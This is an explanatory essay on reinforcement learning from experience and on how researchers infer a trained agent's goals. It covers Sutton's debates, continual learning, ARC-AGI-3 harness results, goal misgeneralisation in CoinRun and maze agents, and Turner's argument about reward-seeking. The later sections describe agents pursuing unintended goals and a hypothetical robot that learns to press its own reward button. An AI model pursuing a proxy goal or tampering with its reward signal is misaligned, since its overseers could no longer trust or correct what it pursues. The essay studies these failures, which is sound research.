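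Their ideal agent learns from one long stream of experience, so it can pursue a goal for months and keep adapting. It acts through sensors and software as well as conversation, and its rewards measure real consequences, such as exam results, instead of a rater's opinion of its advice. It also plans, so learning from experience, in their sense, is not the same as model-free learning. A health assistant, for example, might use a world model to predict how recommending a gym would change the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct the model if the prediction turns out wrong.

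"Welcome to the Era of Experience" predicts that agents will come to learn mostly from their own experience. Its main example, AlphaProof, fits that forecast but not a complete break with human data. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. The paper also cites DeepSeek's reasoning models, which began with pre-training on human text. In both cases, experience added a great deal to a human starting point.

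### Goals and ground truth

Sutton went further later that year in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, but not what would happen if they acted. An agent that predicts an event can check its prediction against what follows, but a language model that has only imitated people can't check what it says in this way, because nothing in its training defines a right thing to say. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton disagreed, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive.

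Sutton used this to reject the idea that pre-training gives an agent useful prior knowledge. Prior knowledge is an early guess about the truth, he said, so where there is no truth there can't be any prior knowledge. That argument works against a model that has only been pre-trained, but not well against one that then goes through reinforcement learning. Once a checker rewards correct answers, there is a right thing to do by Sutton's own definition, and the pre-trained network is a guess about how to do it. The guess can be good because some text, such as a laboratory report or the record of a chess game, describes what happened next.

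As a counterexample, Patel cited the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that these models could have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a special case. The result of a step in a proof follows from known rules, as in ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn what its actions do in the physical world. Software lies somewhere in between, since an agent can run its code and see what happens. Silver and Sutton count this as a move towards learning from experience.

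### Human text as a starting point

Patel thinks imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning has something to reward. For example, suppose the only correct answer to a problem is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A network that picks tokens at random will find the answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. If pre-training raises the chance to one in a hundred, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success 15 per cent of the time.

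Patel agrees that agents will need to keep learning, and he thinks even defenders of language models expect most future computation to go into learning from experience. He asks why a language model can't be the foundation for that learning. He compares starting from a language model to the way people learn from their culture. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, find the right bait and prepare the meat safely. Young hunters copy their elders first and make small changes later.

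Sutton accepted Henrich's account, but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error and prediction learning that people share with other animals. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy. His colleague Khurram Javed made a related point in the Sequoia interview. A child who hears the word "Paris" isn't told how to move its tongue, and the movements that work for one person would produce a different sound from another. But the child hears how the word should sound and can judge its attempts by that. In this example, the child gets its target from imitation and learns to reach it by trial and error, which seems closer to Patel's position than to Sutton's.

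Patel also asked how an agent could learn from very rare rewards, such as the sale of a start-up after ten years. Sutton pointed to value functions. When a chess player captures a piece, winning becomes more likely, so the predicted return rises and reinforces the move at once. A value function helps only after the agent has had enough successes to learn what leads to them. Sutton's other answer, which avoids that problem, was that an agent learns from everything it senses, because every observation can improve its model of the world, and the reward is a small part of that model.

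Many people cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" to justify scaling up language models. Sutton thinks the models only partly fit its argument. They made it possible to use huge amounts of computation, he says, but they also absorb a lot of human knowledge, and the internet is finite. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, because those systems can gather more data and because researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it.

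That forecast could be wrong. If pre-trained networks keep improving as they get more experience, the human text will have been a temporary aid. Starting from human text will prove to be a mistake only if these networks level off and agents trained without it surpass them.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed's more general argument, the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. For example, a new employee can't learn in advance what a particular client prefers. Sutton and Javed conclude that an agent will have to learn more as it goes, however large the training set.

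A small calculation shows why continued learning helps an agent with limited capacity. Suppose an agent alternates between two regions, spending 1,000 steps in each, and must predict a number that is +1 in one region and −1 in the other. It can store only one number. The best fixed prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1 at every step. An agent that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new observation makes large errors just after each change of region, but its average squared error is only about 0.021. An agent that could store both numbers and recognise the regions would make no errors. The hypothesis is that the real world always has more regions than the agent can store.

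Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to try to cover more of the world with synthetic data, because any program that generates the data will represent a far simpler world than the real one. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, to train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who knew what the training data should look like. Sonya Huang, an investor at Sequoia, objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and then adjusted their systems to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers must have corrected those simulators repeatedly, and that an agent with a learned model could make the corrections itself.

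The argument shows why an agent should keep learning, but not why it should begin with nothing, since arithmetic and grammar are useful in every region. Javed accepts this. He says developers can do as much pre-training as they like, and that the real disagreement is over whether the agent should stop learning afterwards.

### Learning in the context and in the weights

Whether language models stop learning depends on what counts as learning. In the example with two regions, a program could follow the fixed rule "predict whatever you saw last". It would be wrong once per move, and its average squared error would be 0.004, lower than that of the agent that kept adjusting its stored number. The program adapts even though its rule never changes, because its input includes the latest observation.

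A language model adapts in the same way within a conversation. Its weights stay fixed, but its context, the text it is working from, grows with each message and tool result, which changes what it does next. Patel gave the example of a model that abandons a wrong approach halfway through a mathematics problem and starts again. Sutton is unimpressed, because the weights never change. Yet a footnote in his paper with Silver defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that adapts its behaviour from experience by any means, including "in-context based on feedback from the environment". By that definition, a language model can learn from experience while its weights are frozen.

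Learning in context is fast and leaves existing knowledge intact, but the context is finite. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens per working day fills a million-token context in 20 days, and then has to summarise or discard some of what it has learned. The fixed weights also limit what the agent can do with its context. Javed mentions people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and at first can't walk. Some learn to walk again by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years, and a written reminder to look down would hardly have been enough to teach them.

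Some companies do update weights after release. The code editor company Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and periodically retrains the model on it. Javed counts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, since one user can't teach a private copy something specific. Updating a large model on one example at a time instead leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the network had already learned.

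### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Continued training can also leave a network less able to learn new things, a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two new kinds of image. Although the later tasks were no harder, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

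In another experiment, the researchers changed the friction between a simulated ant's feet and the floor every two million steps. An agent trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, learned well at first and then did worse and worse. In the networks that lost plasticity, many units had stopped responding to any input, the weights had grown large, and the remaining units carried overlapping information.

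Ordinary training starts with random weights, which give the network a variety of features to build on, and the variety gradually disappears. Continual backpropagation, the researchers' remedy, keeps restoring some of it. The program tracks how useful each hidden unit is by a running average:

u ← η u + (1 − η) |h| Σ |w|

Here h is the unit's output, the sum is over the weights leading out of it, and η sets how slowly the average changes. The program periodically replaces one of the least useful units with a new one that has random incoming weights. In a layer of 1,000 units with a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, this happens about once every 100 steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's behaviour. The program also protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

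With this change, the image network kept learning through thousands of tasks. For the ant, the researchers combined it with a small penalty on large weights. Such penalties also preserved some plasticity even when no units were replaced. The normalised networks that improved value-based reinforcement learning limit weight growth in another way. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood trained agents on each transition once and then discarded it. On several benchmarks, their agents matched the sample efficiency of methods with a replay memory.

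To prevent forgetting, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, the equivalent of the learning rate α. The agent would learn these step sizes, and most would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. In an early version from 1992, Sutton's program raised a weight's step size when successive updates pushed the weight in the same direction and lowered it when they pushed in opposite directions. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the experiments so far used networks far smaller than a modern language model. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from the start, rather than apply the method to an existing one, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

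### OaK, a design that plans

Sutton's proposal for a complete agent is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as a model-based design in which every component learns continually and every weight has its own learned step size. It also builds its own abstractions, in five steps that MIT CSAIL lists in plain words. A household robot might go through them as follows:

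1. Create a new feature. The robot starts computing a signal that is strong when a door is open.
2. Pose a subproblem. The robot sets itself the task of making that signal strong.
3. Learn to solve the subproblem. By trial and error, it finds a reliable way of opening doors. Researchers call such a routine, together with a rule for when to stop, an option.
4. Learn a transition model of the solution. The model predicts where the robot will be when the door is open, how long this will take and how much reward it will collect on the way.
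5. Plan using the model. The robot treats "open the door" as a single action when it decides how to reach the kitchen.

If an option takes k steps, collects a discounted reward R and ends in state s′, its value is

R + γᵏ V(s′)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an option that takes 50 steps, gives no reward along the way and ends in a state worth 10 has a value of about 6.05. A planner with a model of the option can compute this with one prediction, while a planner that looks one step at a time needs 50, and each can add to the error of the last.

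In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because MuZero did both. Javed narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the agent has discovered itself, which MuZero doesn't do because its model predicts one move at a time. OaK hasn't done it on a large scale either. According to galtay's notes on Sutton's talk, Sutton thought some parts of OaK's design seemed done, some were waiting for better continual learning, and others had "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

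Sutton and Javed left another start-up, Keen Technologies, to found Oak Lab in July 2026, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports. Their long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that current hardware can't do this. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so to reach 20 watts by then, the algorithms would have to run on 2,000 watts today. Javed believes they could, but he and Sutton are still developing them.

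### Learning mainly by watching

Like Sutton, LeCun considers language models a dead end, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* (2026). But he gives trial and error a much smaller role than Sutton does. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes an agent that encodes what it perceives, considers a sequence of actions and uses a world model to predict the results. A cost module scores those results, and the agent adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost is low. It can then train a fast policy to imitate its plans, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its searches.

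The world model learns mostly from video. Like Meta's V-JEPA 2, it predicts abstract representations instead of pixels, so it can leave out details such as how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun would use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the estimate of future costs.

He supports this by comparing children with language models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes per second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison shows how much data an agent can get by watching, but not how much it can learn from that data. A video frame is usually almost the same as the one before it, whereas the next sentence of a textbook may contain something new.

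V-JEPA 2's success with robot arms is evidence for LeCun's approach, though the system needed recordings of robot actions as well as video. Watching can also leave cause and effect unclear. An agent that only watches a barometer and the weather may not be able to tell whether the needle's movement causes rain, but it could find out by moving the needle itself. LeCun has since left Meta to develop his approach at his own company, AMI Labs.

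### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 test bears on several of these disputes. It puts an agent into unfamiliar video games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). An agent can't pass by recalling the rules of games it has read about.

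In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the program that connects a model to the benchmark's games and controls what information the model keeps between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long sessions so the model can reuse its work.

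The model was the same in both cases, so the gap of 37 points comes from what Astra could remember while playing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it no longer had to rediscover what it had already worked out.

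An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold improvement to preserved reasoning and compression. Comparisons between models need to use the same harness. The Next Web admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, since these tests.

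Astra's results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that a language model doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with the mechanics written as logical rules. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra learned a model from its own experience and used it to act while its weights stayed frozen.

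Sutton could fairly reply that a game is a limited environment, where Astra's discoveries fit in its context and an agent doesn't have to build on what it learns for months. He also complained to Patel that nobody knows exactly what information developers have given language models, which makes it hard to tell when they are generalising. Astra was trained both on human text and by reinforcement learning, so its scores can't show how much each contributed, but they do show that in-context learning can achieve much more than Sutton suggested.

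Sutton's view of discovery has a similar problem. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his June 2026 argument that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. A month later, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Mathematics may be a favourable case, since a model can often check a proof without running an experiment.

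### Starting from nothing

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing the most radical version of learning from experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" with no pre-training, imitation or human data. Both are investors in the company, and their announcement contains no results. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL, will run its reinforcement learning.

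Go provides the best evidence for the bet. Huang and Lin point to the large gain in rating when AlphaGo Zero dropped human games, but it also differed in many other ways from the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but began by imitating human games and relied on some features that people had designed. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. This suggests that human knowledge was at least unnecessary in Go, and may have done some harm.

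But Go is unusually easy to start learning without human examples. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so even when it plays at random, it wins about half its games and learns something from every result. StarCraft II is harder to start learning this way, because a player has to gather resources, build an army and manage it before winning. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oh and two other new Ineffable cofounders worked on with Silver, began by imitating human players. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but people had chosen a series of intermediate rewards to guide it.

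An agent that starts from nothing therefore needs an environment where a complete beginner sometimes succeeds and the tasks get harder as the agent improves. Huang and Lin say that Ineffable's agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". If people have to build that world, Sutton and Javed's objection to synthetic data will also apply, because any world people can build will be much smaller than the real one.

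## How can one tell whether a trained agent has a goal?

Training produces a network of numbers, and nobody writes a goal into them, whether the agent starts from human text or from scratch. Researchers have to watch the trained agent in new situations or look inside the network to find out what it will pursue.

### Reward, ascribed goal and represented goal

Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each gram of dust it collects, and most of the dust is in the kitchen. An observer might say that the robot's goal is to reach the kitchen, because that predicts where it goes. But the network might steer it there only by responding to the colour of the kitchen tiles, and nobody might notice until the owner puts the same tiles in the bathroom and the robot goes there too. The reward used in training, the goal an observer ascribes to the robot and the goal its network represents (if it represents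 one) can therefore all differ.

Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that a goal combines with new knowledge to change what the agent does. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. A habit doesn't change in this way, which is why psychologists use outcome devaluation to tell habits from goal-directed behaviour.

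A reward function can't express every goal. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 theorem about rewards that depend only on the current situation. In any finite environment, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward can reproduce. For example, suppose an agent passes through two rooms and has to turn the same way in both. Left-left and right-right have the same combined value as left-right and right-left, because both pairs contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

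### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The calculation starts with a guess at the goal, in the form of a utility function U that gives each outcome a number. It then needs a prediction of how an agent with that goal would behave. To avoid assuming that the agent is perfect, MacDermott and colleagues use policies that are as random as possible for a given level of success:

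π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

For a single decision, Q(s, a) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score of the real policy π is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

where the sum covers the agent's decisions, |A| is the number of actions, and E is the average over what the real agent does. The score measures how much better the guessed goal predicts the agent than a random guess would.

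In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The best value of β is log 2, because exp(β) is then 2, exp(−β) is ½, and the predicted chance of moving towards the cheese is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guesses it is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

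These scores measure the strength of the evidence for a goal. Ten perfect choices are 1,024 times as likely from a perfect cheese-seeker as from a mouse moving at random. Ten typical choices by the 80 per cent mouse, eight of them towards the cheese, are only about seven times as likely from such a mouse as from a random one.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese's position predicts its moves just as well. An agent always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

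MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. When they widened the target from one square to four, the best policy's score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when their program searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behavior better.

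An agent's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of taking those actions, so the researcher has to choose outcomes other than the agent's own behaviour. The score also covers only the situations tested, so two goals that predict the same behaviour in those situations get the same score.

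### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Some ambiguity about an agent's reward function is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. Ambiguity matters when two reward functions favour the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as a ranking of the kinds of experience an agent might have, and give the example of walking to a park. If you only want to get there, all routes are equivalent, but if you also want coffee, the routes past the café are better. An observer can't tell which goal you have if the only open route passes the café.

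Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues proved that, by their measure, an agent that can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one will appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier one. An agent working towards something next week therefore also seems to be aiming at whatever it has to achieve by tomorrow.

An agent's goals are even harder to infer when its model of the world is wrong. Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's model from its choices because they set its goals themselves. An observer who wants to infer the goals needs to know the model. If a robot goes to an empty cupboard, it may be fetching a cup that its model wrongly places there, or the cupboard may be its destination. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by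 Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's model and the real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

Experiments can identify the goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. The agent has to see the whole state, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer has to be able to design those environments. Real agents also fail through lack of skill, which can look like lack of interest. Arghal and colleagues therefore recommend examining an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. (They applied this to a language model, a kind of agent that raises further questions about lasting goals.)

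### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

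The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure of skill, in which an agent gets stuck or dies. The reward function was correct throughout, but the training levels gave the agents no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end.

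Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent running right often hits one by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the whole difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

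Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation, and more randomness reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The coin's position in training only had to vary enough to separate the coin from the end of the level.

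Even "go to the end" was too simple a description. PPO trains a critic (a value function) alongside the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change its estimates. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the policy had been seeking the positions with the highest values, the agent should have stopped next to the wall, but it went through all 114 times it reached it. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its value function would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

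Agents can also come to pursue a means to the reward. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so going for keys was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected every key, although half the keys were useless.

### A network that follows the cheese

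Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area in the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues tested the agent on about 5,200 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, and in many of the others it went to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so it wasn't choosing at random. It was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. An agent weighing up the effort of the journey should respond to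 walking distance, since it can't go through walls, whereas straight-line distance has more to do with what the agent sees.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, the position of the highest numbers changed with the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the agent's moves, the researchers replaced their numbers with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

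The researchers then set one number in one channel to 5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 numbers unchanged. The agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that matched the edited number. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. On small mazes without cheese, the edited agent took each step along the direct route to the chosen square with an average probability of 0.647, which rose to 0.695 when the researchers edited all eleven channels. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive by a detour. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

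Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations, but the channels may record where the cheese is without making the agent seek it. In a further test, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese's presence makes to the network's activity. The agent then often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese, but adding the same difference did not make it seek the cheese more. Both results would be expected if the edits change what the network perceives. The experiment shows that the agent's behaviour depends on an internal record of the cheese's position, and that this record works in new mazes, but it doesn't identify what makes the agent seek the cheese.

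An easier way to see what a policy has learned is to train one that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree's rules worked for that layout, but they showed that the agent hadn't learned to reach the goal in general. Such trees are practical for small problems, but most of the agents whose goals are disputed are large networks.

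### Goals or a bundle of habits?

Mini and colleagues conclude that their network has several "context-dependent goals". A sceptic could call these context-dependent habits, with nearby cheese triggering one routine and its absence triggering another.

That describes well how the agent selects a target, but it is less accurate about what happens next, because the agent takes different routes through mazes it has never seen to reach the same kind of place. If a goal is an outcome towards which behaviour steers across changes of circumstance, then reaching the cheese is a goal, at least when the cheese is close. The case for a goal is weaker in CoinRun, because an agent that carries on through the end wall isn't steering towards any particular place. A rule such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour.

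Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether an agent has a goal. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule linking observations to actions. The test correctly sorted paths that they had constructed in a small grid. They didn't apply it to CoinRun, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow.

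These agents have only habits by the outcome-devaluation standard that psychologists use for rats. The maze network has no memory and its weights no longer change, so it could not learn that cheese had become worthless. An agent that plans with a learned reward predictor could learn this, so how an agent selects its actions affects which tests for goals it can pass.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether a trained agent's preferences are consistent with one another. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained 96 of them again with a different goal. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had shapes or a colour that no agent had trained on.

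Nothing in training had required sensible choices between two objects. Brown and Young tested whether a single score for each object could explain the choices, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

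This is evidence against the agents having a collection of unrelated reactions. It doesn't show that they were comparing outcomes, since they might have produced the same pattern by responding more strongly to objects that looked more like the ones they had trained on. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The reward alone evidently doesn't determine which feature an agent will follow.

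Brown and Young also found that after the second stage of training, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when those features no longer earned a reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about the new feature. Training on a red cross and then a red ring could therefore produce different preferences from training on the same goals in reverse order. Brown and Young predict these preferences by simulating how a few numbers, which represent how strongly different features attract the agent, change during each stage. They report that this method also works for types of training sequence it wasn't fitted to. The networks were small and trained for 3 million steps per stage, so it is unknown how long such preferences would last in a larger agent.

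### Training that exposes the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why rare counterexamples may fail to correct an agent. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end, and otherwise plays perfectly, loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible return, it can stop with this agent. The paper proves that a policy like this exists whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the error that training tolerates, but it doesn't prove that training will find one. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels helped greatly, although an agent that ignored the coin would have lost only about 1 per cent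 of its reward, because it would often have hit the coin by accident.

Their remedy is to select training levels by the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

regret = max V(π′) − V(π)

where V is the expected return in that level and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary, which is a program that selects the levels, looks for those with the highest regret. If the agent always runs to the end, the adversary can present only levels where this misses the coin. The agent's average loss then rises from 0.01 to as much as 1, so training can no longer overlook it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's regret is within ε of the lowest achievable against a perfect adversary, its return will be within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels.

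In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, but they sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. In practice, adversaries don't always find the levels that reveal a wrong goal. The proof also requires that such levels be available in training and that the reward be correct in them. The second condition may be hard to meet, because designers are most likely to specify the reward badly in unusual situations.

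When an agent can see new levels but gets no reward in them, a person can still tell it which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues used a method called ACE to compare images from the new levels with those from training and produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one example of each and picked the coin. After further training on that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, without the person's answer, got it in 65.42 per cent. Aligned AI, the company that owns ACE, hasn't published the algorithm in the paper, and CoinRun is a favourable test because the two candidates are easy to tell apart in a picture.

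## Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

The CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level because doing so always coincided with reward during training. An agent that could represent the reward signal itself might learn to pursue that instead, because the signal coincides with reward even more reliably. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever the robot puts litter in a bin. The robot might learn to pursue tidy rooms or button presses, and its behaviour would look the same either way until it could press the button itself.

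In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent need not adopt the aim of its training procedure. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Many people expected successful reinforcement learning to produce such agents, since its formal aim is to maximise the return.

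### Reward as a training signal

In a policy-gradient update, the return G only multiplies the change in the weights, so the network doesn't have to receive G as an input or represent it. When the robot bins some litter, its network is processing images of litter and bins, so the update strengthens responses such as grabbing litter in the centre of its view. A more capable robot may later work out that the button triggers these updates. According to Turner, this knowledge alone does not motivate it to press the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with litter and not its interest in the button.

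Turner first described this as reward reinforcing the computations that came before it. He withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. An update makes an action more likely in similar situations, but it may do so by changing parts of the network that contributed little to the original choice. His revised claim is that reward shapes the network by making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

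One objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but the proofs, such as the one for Q-learning, assume thorough exploration. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real people may never try the drug, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A capable agent might also avoid the button on purpose, if it predicted that pressing it would change its goals and leave the litter on the floor.

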